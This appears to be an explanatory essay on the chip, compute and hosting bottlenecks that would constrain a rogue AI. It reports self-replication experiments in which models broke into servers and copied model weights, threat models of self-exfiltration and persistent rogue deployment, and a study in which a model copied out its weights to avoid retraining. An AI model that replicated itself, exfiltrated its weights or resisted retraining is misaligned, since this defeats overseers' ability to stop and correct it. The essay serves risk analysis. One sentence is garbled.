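# Which physical bottlenecks would limit a misaligned AI

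## What a chokepoint is and what a rogue AI would need

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Researchers disagree about how likely such systems are to become dangerous and about how much one could do if it turned against people. The second disagreement is largely about physical resources. AI systems run on specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and both the chips and the data centres depend on a long chain of factories and mines. Some people think this dependence would hold a misaligned AI back, while others think it could gain power or do enormous damage with hardly any equipment of its own.

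The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, outlines the danger in three steps in *Takeover Not Required* (2025). AI systems become more powerful, then develop goals that humans could not survive, and then acquire enough "operational capacity" to carry those goals out. Physical bottlenecks matter mostly for the third step. The evidence on the second step is still thin. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and covers only systems released up to mid-2025. Newer models have given more cause for concern. The UK's AI Security Institute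 found two 2026 models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, directing sustained and potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations during tests, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

### The terms

A misaligned AI has unintended aims, but it may still run inside its developer's systems, where people check its work and can stop it. Uuk and colleagues point out that good enough safety measures could keep such an AI under control. It becomes a rogue AI when it acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, though people disagree about where that line falls. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Haggstrom noted in *Going rogue* that one article about the break-in insisted the models had not gone "rogue" at all.

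The related term "rogue deployment," from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, refers to AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. They may run on someone else's servers or on the developer's own, so an AI can go rogue without "escaping."

If an AI did leave, it would have to take its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models.

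Training a model takes a very large number of chips, while running it, which is called inference, takes far fewer. On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares the two to what Microsoft spent developing Windows and what it costs one person to run Windows at home. A rogue AI that had its own weights would need only enough chips for inference, at least until it tried to train a better successor.

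A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits what an actor can do, whether or not anyone intervenes. A chokepoint is a bottleneck that a few identifiable parties control and could close. Rain is a bottleneck for a farmer in a dry valley, but nobody controls it. If the valley's water instead arrives through a canal with one gate, the gate is a chokepoint.

The difference matters because people often treat a bottleneck as a safeguard. A shortage slows a rogue AI without anyone having to act, but it also slows everyone else and can ease without anyone deciding that it should. A chokepoint only has an effect if someone uses it. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models can be copied and money can cross borders, but an AI site drawing hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers, a grid connection and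 usually several official approvals. These inputs are controllable because they are hard to hide and hard to move. The argument applies to AI that needs a site of that size, but a few copies of a finished model don't need one.

A low-mass route is a way to gain influence or do harm that needs little equipment, material or energy of one's own. It can still rely on things other people own. Someone who hires a courier, for example, depends on a van, a road and fuel, but does not have to own or build them. The usual candidates are software, money, persuasion and self-replicating biology.

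### The argument from industry and the argument from reach

The case for reassurance is that AI needs machines, machines need industry, and people run the industry. In a reply to predictions of sudden extinction, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, because people run the power plants and make the replacement parts, and each step in manufacturing advanced chips has only a few key players.

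Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is the best-known statement of the other side. Karnofsky deliberately avoids assuming superintelligence. He supposes an AI with no body that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer, then asks how many such AIs there would be.

Using a framework from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training the first such system takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. The computing power used to train the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age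 population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

Karnofsky then argues that if a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet, people would be right to worry, and that a large population of AIs without bodies deserves the same worry. Such AIs could make money by trading or research. They could win over human allies through persuasion, threats or honest offers, and those allies could rent servers and buy property. They could also stay on a company's machines while seeming to do the company's work. Karnofsky grants that the possibility of being shut down would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe from shutdown.

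This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the AIs cooperate with each other against people, which the essay stipulates and leaves for later discussion. The second is that the AIs start with several hundred million copies. Those copies belong to whoever owns the computers that did the training, and a single rogue copy would have to obtain its computers from people who were using them for something else. Karnofsky does consider this case. If people used only a small share of the world's computers for human-level AI, the rest would be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder", capacity that a few copies could rent or break into and then fill with more copies. The estimate of several hundred million copies doesn't show how easily they could do so in practice.

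In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim about a more powerful system. He writes that a sufficiently powerful intelligence needs only a "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" on the world, meaning a connection that carries a fair amount of information, such as Internet access or a conversation with people. From there, he expects it would have little difficulty working its way up to overwhelming capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure.

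Karnofsky's AIs win by numbers and by using what people have already built, while Yudkowsky's wins by inventing technology that makes human industry unnecessary. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the assumption that a mind can do this quickly, without years of building and experiment. His later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first, according to The Spectator. So his camp and the reassuring side both expect an AI to depend on people for a while, but they disagree about how long that would last and whether it would give people any real power over the AI in the meantime.

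The journalist Timothy B. Lee, writing beneath an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, criticised Karnofsky's claim that AIs could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Lee supposes that an AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. It would still need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. It would also need to recruit skilled staff, some of whom would work out what they were building and report it. A remote island would first need ports and airports, which might take years to build, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops might produce small arms, but Lee doubts that anyone could win a global war with those. He concludes that governments would notice the project and stop it long before it became a global threat.

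Karnofsky's essay suggests one reply, which is that the AIs may not have to build an army in secret because people may build one and hand it over. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps to let it operate large numbers of robots and weapons. Lee, answering another reader, agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. Lee proposes keeping AI away from the controls of weapons and key infrastructure.

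This seems to me-free reading of the exchange leaves Lee ahead on one point and Karnofsky on another.

Lee has the stronger argument on one point and Karnofsky on another. Lee's objection is strong against an AI that has to build its own arsenal from nothing, but much weaker against one that takes over equipment already in service or has a goal short of conquest.

In another exchange under the same article, a reader pointed out that millions of people already take direction from automated systems, such as navigation apps. Lee could not see how anyone could get from traffic jams to ruling the world. The reader answered that it depends on what "taking over the world" means, and that pushing politics in a bad direction would be harmful enough. Lee agreed that AI might well have unpredictable effects on politics, but said that was a very different claim from human extinction.

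### Three aims

The bottlenecks that would limit a rogue AI depend on what it is trying to do. Much of the argument over whether it would need bodies and factories comes from treating several aims as one.

The most modest aim for a rogue AI is to keep running. For this it needs its weights, enough chips for inference, electricity, and somebody or something to maintain the machines. It does not need to train anything, and it can do without a chip factory in the short term. Someone could still stop it by finding the machines and turning them off.

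Doing harm or gaining influence requires other things: a network connection, accounts, money, or people willing to act. It also requires running time, though perhaps not much. An AI that could do its damage in an afternoon would not need its servers after that, while one that hoped to build influence over years would have to keep running throughout.

The third aim is to operate without people. In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defined a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need the whole industrial supply chain, from quartz mines and chip plants to power stations, along with robots to run and repair it. Nearly every physical bottleneck affects this aim. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss an intermediate case, an AI civilisation that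 supplies all the expertise itself but still relies on humans for physical work.

The argument from industry is strongest against the third aim. An AI with long-term goals would have good reason not to kill the people who keep its power on. But Planned Obsolescence points out that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical work, as many human rulers have depended on farmers. An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but this gives them leverage only if they know what is happening and can refuse together.

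### Four tests

Whether a given bottleneck would hold back a rogue AI comes down to four questions, asked separately for each aim:

1. Does the aim need this input?
2. Would closing it have an effect soon, given existing stocks?
3. Are there substitutes?
4. Can someone see the problem and close the input in time?

Suppose the police want to stop a driver who is leaving town, and somebody proposes halting petrol deliveries to every filling station in the region. The proposal passes the first test, because the car needs petrol. But the driver has a full tank, say 50 litres, which is enough for about 800 kilometres at 6 litres per 100 kilometres. The driver could also switch to a train or borrow a car. By the time the police learn that the driver has left and persuade the fuel companies to stop deliveries, the driver has probably arrived. Stopping deliveries would also strand everyone else in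 the region.

Petrol is still important. If the police had been dealing with a taxi firm that meant to operate all year, the same measure would have hurt it within days. The driver and the firm need the same input, but they differ in their aim and the time available. A roadblock could stop the driver at once because it acts on the car, not the fuel supply, but it works only if the police know which road to block.

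Closing a chip factory cuts off the supply of new chips, but a rogue AI could still use those already installed. AI Impacts puts the working life of these processors at about five to seven years. Switching off the particular machines on which a rogue AI is running could work in minutes, provided that somebody knows which machines they are and has the authority to act.

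## Chip factories and materials, and the chips already in use

Very few companies can make AI chips, so people who want a physical limit on AI often start with the chip factories. The United States and its allies have already used this concentration to restrict China's access to chips. The effect of the same measure on a rogue AI would depend on how the supply of new chips compares with the number already in use.

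### From design to finished chip

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of them. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The finished design is a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout, which most designers send to another company's factory.

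The factory prints the layout onto silicon with light. For the finest details it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which can print features smaller than a virus. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until around 2019. A newcomer might be quicker because it could learn from ASML's example, but it would probably still need many years.

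TSMC's factories make nearly all leading AI chips, whichever firm designed them. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, though TSMC is also investing in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The Arizona project gives a rough idea of how long a replacement would take. TSMC announced its first plant there in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024, about four and a half years later. Anyone trying to replace TSMC without its staff would probably take longer, because TSMC was the most experienced company in the business and could send its own engineers and buy ASML's machines. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists talent and know-how as a separate input from equipment and from knowledge that people can write down.

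The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. Epoch AI thinks HBM was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

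The memory then has to be joined to the processor in a single package. TSMC also does most of this work, and its process for it, CoWoS, has limited capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats packaging, memory and processor wafers as a worldwide pool of supply that all chip designers draw on. New packaging plants are also slow to build. When SK Hynix announced one for HBM in Indiana in 2024, it planned to start production in 2028.

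Purified materials are the least concentrated part of the chain. Chipmakers start from wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The wafers have to be extremely pure and smooth, since a small flaw can ruin a chip. About five companies make most of the world's large wafers, and the two biggest, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are Japanese. If one stopped production, the others could make up some of the shortfall. A factory also has to test a new supplier's material before using it in production, so even an easy replacement takes months.

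China's experience is the closest thing to a test of how fast a determined country can replace the whole chip supply chain. China is rich and has a large electronics industry, but the substitute it has built over several years is still small. In 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and Huawei turned to a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that five years later those chips made up roughly 6 percent of the AI chips sold. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including what China makes for itself, compared with 72 percent in the United States. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

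The chip supply chain has chokepoints that governments can close to a particular country. How soon a closure takes effect depends on the step. If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the ones it has, at least while spare parts lasted. If TSMC stopped packaging AI chips, deliveries would end much sooner. Closing ASML's step, which has the fewest suppliers, is therefore one of the slowest ways to cut the supply of chips.

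It would also be hard to close the factories without disrupting other industries. TSMC makes smartphone chips too, and the HBM makers supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles. In 2025, demand from AI pushed up prices in all those industries. Stopping only the packaging of AI chips would disrupt them less than shutting whole factories.

### The stock of chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations each can do per second by the number an H100 can do. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them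 count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses rated speeds, and real performance varies with the task. Most of the estimates for individual chips could also be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Some of those chips were not yet running at the end of 2025. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if buyers take three months to install them, or about 12 million if they take six.

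The stock of AI chips has been growing very fast, though a little slower than the usual figure of 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). Epoch AI got that figure by fitting a trend to the computing capacity sold each quarter through late 2025. That period includes the surge after ChatGPT, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI now finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The stock itself tripled during 2025. A headline figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026 has computing capacity growing 2.6 times in a year. If that rate applies to the stock as well as to sales, the total would be roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by that autumn.

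If the stock of chips grows by a factor of 3.3 each year and none are retired, about 30 percent of it is more than a year old, because last year's stock was 1/3.3 of today's. Only about 9 percent is more than two years old. The stock tripled in 2025, so a third of it was more than a year old at the end of that year. If the more recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year continued, the share would settle at 40 percent.

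Closing the chip factories would not shrink the stock of AI chips much in the first year or two. Most of the world's AI capacity comes from very recent deliveries, so most of the chips are nearly new, and Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years.

If every chip factory had closed at the end of 2025, the computing capacity in operation would probably still have grown at first, because companies had bought chips that they had not yet switched on. If installation took three months, these chips amounted to about 4 million H100-equivalents, and switching them on would have raised capacity by a quarter. If installation took six months, capacity would have risen by two thirds. Nvidia and other sellers also hold some unsold chips, which Epoch's totals leave out.

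With the factories shut, older chips would also stay useful for longer, because no better chips would come out to replace them. AI companies normally stop training their best models on a chip because a better one has become available. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release.

### Who owns the stock

A few companies own most of the chips already in use, which creates another chokepoint. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All five answer to the US government, which makes them much easier to deal with than thousands of separate owners would be.

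The other 29 percent is still almost 6 million H100-equivalents. Part of it belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese firms. A significant minority of the world total belongs to buyers that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists only as "other".

A chip's owner doesn't always decide what runs on it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceX's. Together they were using about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the capacity in operation, assuming chips take three months to install. Other users had the rest, for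 purposes ranging from advertising to biology.

### Why running a model takes so little

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it processes an enormous number of tokens while its developers adjust its weights. When people use the model, it processes only the tokens they want it to read or write.

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, shows the difference in scale between training a model and running one copy of it. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use, or 1.9 × 10^11 operations per token for this model. That implies about 30 trillion tokens of training. One copy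 writing 100 tokens a second would need more than 9,000 years to produce that much text.

Developers finish the job in months by using thousands of chips at once. On paper an H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Suppose it averages a sixth of that, since training often uses slower, more precise arithmetic and the chips spend some of their time waiting for data. A three-month training run would then need roughly this many:

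| Model | Training operations (Epoch AI's estimate) | H100s for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2,200 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 190,000 |

Developing a new model takes even more computing than these figures show. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its research and development computing in 2024 for research and experiments, not for the final training runs.

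The number of chips needed to run a trained model depends mainly on how much memory the model takes up. The leading open-weight models have about a trillion parameters, which take up a terabyte at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 13 of them. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and servers usually hold eight chips, so 16 chips is a sensible number. That is less than a hundredth of the number used to train Kimi K2.5. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which is common, reduces the number to eight, usually with a small loss of quality.

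A misaligned AI would need far more chips to run many copies of itself than to run one. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it used about as much computing power to run its models as to develop them. An AI operating on that scale would need about as many chips as a developer like OpenAI.

### One ten-thousandth of the stock

One ten-thousandth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 2,000. They could hold 125 copies of a one-terabyte model, at 16 H100-equivalents per copy. Counting only the 16 million that were probably running gives 1,600 H100-equivalents and 100 copies. Using the half-byte format doubles both numbers of copies. These estimates assume that an H100-equivalent has the same memory as an H100, which is roughly right for Nvidia's B200 but too low for some newer chips.

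A hundred copies of an AI can do more than a hundred workers' worth of tasks. The chips must fetch the model's weights from memory at each step of generating text, but one fetch can serve many tasks at once. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how an operator can trade speed for a lower cost per token on a given set of chips, within limits set by arithmetic, memory, and the speed of the connections between chips. An AI short of hardware but not in a hurry could get more work from the same machines by accepting slower output.

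The table's figure for training Kimi K2.5 is also close to 2,000 H100s. The same small fraction of the world's stock could therefore either run about a hundred copies of a strong open-weight model or train one new model of that kind in a little over three months, if somebody had already done the research.

### How far behind the open models are

A rogue AI built on an open-weight model would not have to steal weights. How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January, on an index that combines many tests. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored in November 2025.

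The average gap of 8 points is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the open models are noticeably weaker at any given moment. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cyber skills, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

Smaller models can run on one consumer chip. Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a single top-of-the-range gaming card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on a set of very hard science questions, about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Grok 4, released the same month as EXAONE, scored 87 percent.

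That estimate needs more caution than the four-month one. Its data end in August 2025, more than a year ago, so it doesn't cover the models of 2026. Developers of small models are also more likely to tune them for particular tests, and Epoch warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The difference seems likely to show in long tasks with many steps, which a rogue AI would need to do well. Gaming cards also matter because Epoch's total of 20 million H100-equivalents doesn't include them, so the stock of hardware that can run small models is larger than that total.

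### If the factories closed

If every factory in the chain had stopped at the end of 2025, the stock of chips would have stayed near 20 million H100-equivalents. With growth of 2.5 to 3.3 times a year, it would otherwise have reached 50 to 66 million after one year and 125 to 218 million after two. The world would therefore have had 60 to 70 percent less capacity after one year and 84 to 91 percent less after two. Chips would also have stopped improving, whereas each new generation had been providing more computing power for the same money.

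This would be a serious obstacle to the AI populations in Karnofsky's argument. If each copy of a one-terabyte model took 16 chips, the world's 20 million AI chips would hold 1.25 million copies. Each copy would have to handle 240 tasks at once to do the work of 300 million separate AIs. More efficient software could reduce the number of chips needed, but an AI that wanted a population this large would have good reason to want the chip factories open.

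A closure would limit the training of more powerful successors without preventing it. On the assumptions behind the table, a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's would occupy nearly all of the world's AI chips for three months, and developers would run into practical limits well before that point. But a run the size of Grok 4's needs only about 1 percent of those chips, and the five leading developers could more than double their computing power by outbidding other users. Epoch AI points out that companies can go on researching and training new models with a fixed amount of computing power. They also keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. For this reason, Epoch AI expects in *Is a compute crunch coming* that smaller, cheaper future models will quickly match today's best.

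A complete halt in chip production would at first have little effect on a rogue AI that was already running. It needs nothing from TSMC or ASML to keep going on 16 chips, or on one gaming card if it is small enough. If it was paying for its computers, its costs would rise. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in 2026, when supply was still growing but demand grew faster, and a complete halt would presumably raise it much more. Hospitals, universities and the people trying to catch the AI would face the same prices.

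Closing the chip factories would be a poor response to an emergency, because it would take a year or more to make a large difference, and an AI that could do its harm in days or weeks would have done it by then. The case for closing them in advance is stronger, for people who think the next generation of models would be too dangerous to build and want to delay it. Even then, about 20 million H100-equivalents would remain, or twice that if they waited until late 2026.

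## Getting and keeping computers without permission

A rogue AI can run on chips that somebody else owns, powers and repairs. It would need four things: its weights, or those of another model good enough for its purposes; machines with enough memory to hold them; a way onto those machines, by paying or breaking in; and a way to stay there once people start looking for it.

Computers are the only physical thing a misaligned AI would need to get here. Its weights are a file, which for a mid-sized open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B is about 119 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick. Getting and keeping access to the computers depends on accounts, security and whether people notice.

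The machines are also fairly cheap to rent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, 16 H100s, enough to hold a one-terabyte model, cost $350,000 to $560,000 a year. A smaller model can run on a single A100, the H100's predecessor, for $1 to $2 an hour. That is $9,000 to $18,000 a year, roughly what a full-time job at the US federal minimum wage pays.

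### Inside the developer and outside it

The four needs look very different depending on whether a rogue deployment runs on the developer's own machines or on someone else's.

Agents inside the developer start with nearly everything they need. The weights are already on the company's servers, the chips are among the best in the world, and the company pays the bill. At the end of 2025, 16 chips would have been about one hundred-thousandth of the computing power OpenAI was using. But the company controls all of those machines and can turn off the ones the agents are using once it knows which they are.

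To run outside the developer's systems, an agent must first get the model's weights out, unless it uses an open-weight model, and then find machines and a way onto them. If it succeeds, there is "no single off switch", as Air and colleagues write. Stopping it becomes much harder because the machines may belong to many owners in several countries.

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on how its own models might sabotage its work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed it. The report lists nine routes to a later catastrophe, including two separate ways a model could run without permission. In "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", a model copies its own weights out of the company and runs elsewhere. In "persistent rogue internal deployment", agents run unnoticed inside the developer. Those agents would be well placed to copy the weights, so the second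 route could lead to the first.

### The threat model and its history

METR has worked on the outside case since 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines an ability called "autonomous replication and adaptation". To have it, an AI must be able to do several things by itself, including making money and spending it on more computing power.

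The definition does not require the AI to steal its own weights, because METR wanted a threshold that would still help assess the risk if a person had already leaked or stolen them. This choice has proved sensible now that open-weight models are quite capable.

In November 2024 METR published "The Rogue Replication Threat Model", which treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. Such agents could be dangerous without being superhuman, since a decent engineer can rent servers, pay bills and keep software running. AI chips are spread around the world, and a few can run in an ordinary building. If the agents were working in dozens of places, somebody would have to find every one. Governments have rarely eliminated a criminal hacking network completely, even with great effort, and they might do no better against AIs of roughly human ability.

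That claim is about how hard it would be to get rid of such agents. It does not imply that they could take over the world, or even do much damage, while they kept running.

AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety policies, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's policy at first required stricter safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously. The 2024 version turned this ability into a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to the ones it researches, so a high score no longer delays a release. There is a case for these changes, because copying does little harm unless the copies go on to do something harmful, but models got much better at replicating over the same period.

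### Testing one step at a time

The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that divides replication into four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new machines, and staying there. The tests include simplified versions of passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at the two later stages, setting themselves up on the new machines and staying there. The Institute judged that models of that time were unlikely to complete every stage in real conditions.

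A score of 60 percent on separate tasks can overstate an AI's ability to complete them in sequence. If an AI has a 60 percent chance of passing each of the four stages, and success at one doesn't affect the others, its chance of passing all four on the first try is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. A real agent could often try again, so its eventual chance might be much higher. But it can't retry everything, and a clumsy first attempt that alerts a security team will make the second harder.

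Newer work still measures replication one sub-task at a time. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes to estimate a model's ability to replicate by aggregating its success rates on sub-tasks such as retrieving weights and copying files between machines. Whether this works will depend on how the researchers combine the scores, because an average can be high even if the model almost always fails at one necessary step.

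### Testing the whole chain

Other researchers have had models go through the steps in sequence. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model set up a working copy of itself in 70 percent of attempts. The copy included all the weights, so it could keep running on a local network with no outside connection. But the researchers had given the model access to the machine it copied itself to, so it did not have to break in.

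Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade Research, added the break-in. They built a server with one deliberate and fairly easy weakness and no defences. They told an AI agent which server to attack and instructed it to put a working model there, and after that nobody helped it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request. The whole project took more than 1,000 runs. These are the results for the first server, leaving out runs in which the model refused to take part:

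| Model | Whose weights it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% |
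| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private, so their models had no weights of their own to copy and installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their scores, including the 81 percent for Opus 4.6, therefore measure how well they can break into an easy server and run another model on it. The samples are also small. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent.

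The improvement came in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but got the weights onto it in only 8. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 runs and got the weights across in all 35. The older model lacked the skill to reliably move a very large file and get a model running on an unfamiliar machine. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that models were weakest at this stage. For these simple servers, that weakness seems to have mostly disappeared within a year.

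Copies could also make further copies. In the laboratory setup, a Qwen3.5-122B agent running on a copied system succeeded against a second server in 9 percent of runs, and against a third in 6 percent. Multiplying these rates by the 19 percent for the first server gives an agent with one attempt at each server about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding against all three.

After a single instruction on a machine in Canada, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in an unbroken chain to the United States, then Finland, then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it. They had rented and prepared all four machines and made sure each copy would find the next server where it expected to.

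In the wild, a copy would have to find its own target, which matters much more than speed. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations typically need about ten days to notice an intrusion, according to a Mandiant figure cited by Air and colleagues. The copies would run out of machines they could get into long before they reached the 16 million or more that doubling every hour would produce in a day, which is about the number of H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. A suitable server needs AI chips with enough memory, has to be reachable over the Internet, and has to have a weakness the agent can use. Few servers on the open Internet have such chips, and the paper suggests that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

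This is a hardware limit of a sort, but it depends on where the chips are and how well their owners look after them, and has little to do with the total number of chips. It may loosen as good models get smaller and more servers get AI chips. But real companies have defences that the test servers lacked, and they rarely make it so easy to get from a website to control of the machine that runs it.

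Air and colleagues see two extra barriers for a rogue frontier model. It would have to get its weights out of the developer's systems or somehow recreate them, and it might need specialised equipment and far more hardware to run. They don't expect these barriers to stay as high, because small open-weight models keep improving and a capable AI might find a way to use one. But an AI that did so would lose some of its ability. It might also lose its goals, since a Qwen model installed by Claude, for example, would not necessarily share Claude's goals, so an AI that wanted to preserve its goals would have a reason to run on its own weights.

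*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting rogue agents from public information, came out a month after the Palisade paper and still described current agents as "not yet capable of fully autonomous replication" using publicly available techniques. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because although the Palisade agents did every step from break-in to working copy, people had chosen and prepared the targets.

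The Palisade agents were also following instructions. The UK AI Security Institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests up to 2025, but models have tried in experiments that gave them a motive. In one, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. Such results show that a model under pressure can behave this way, but they provide very little evidence about how often it would happen in ordinary use.

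### METR's look inside four companies

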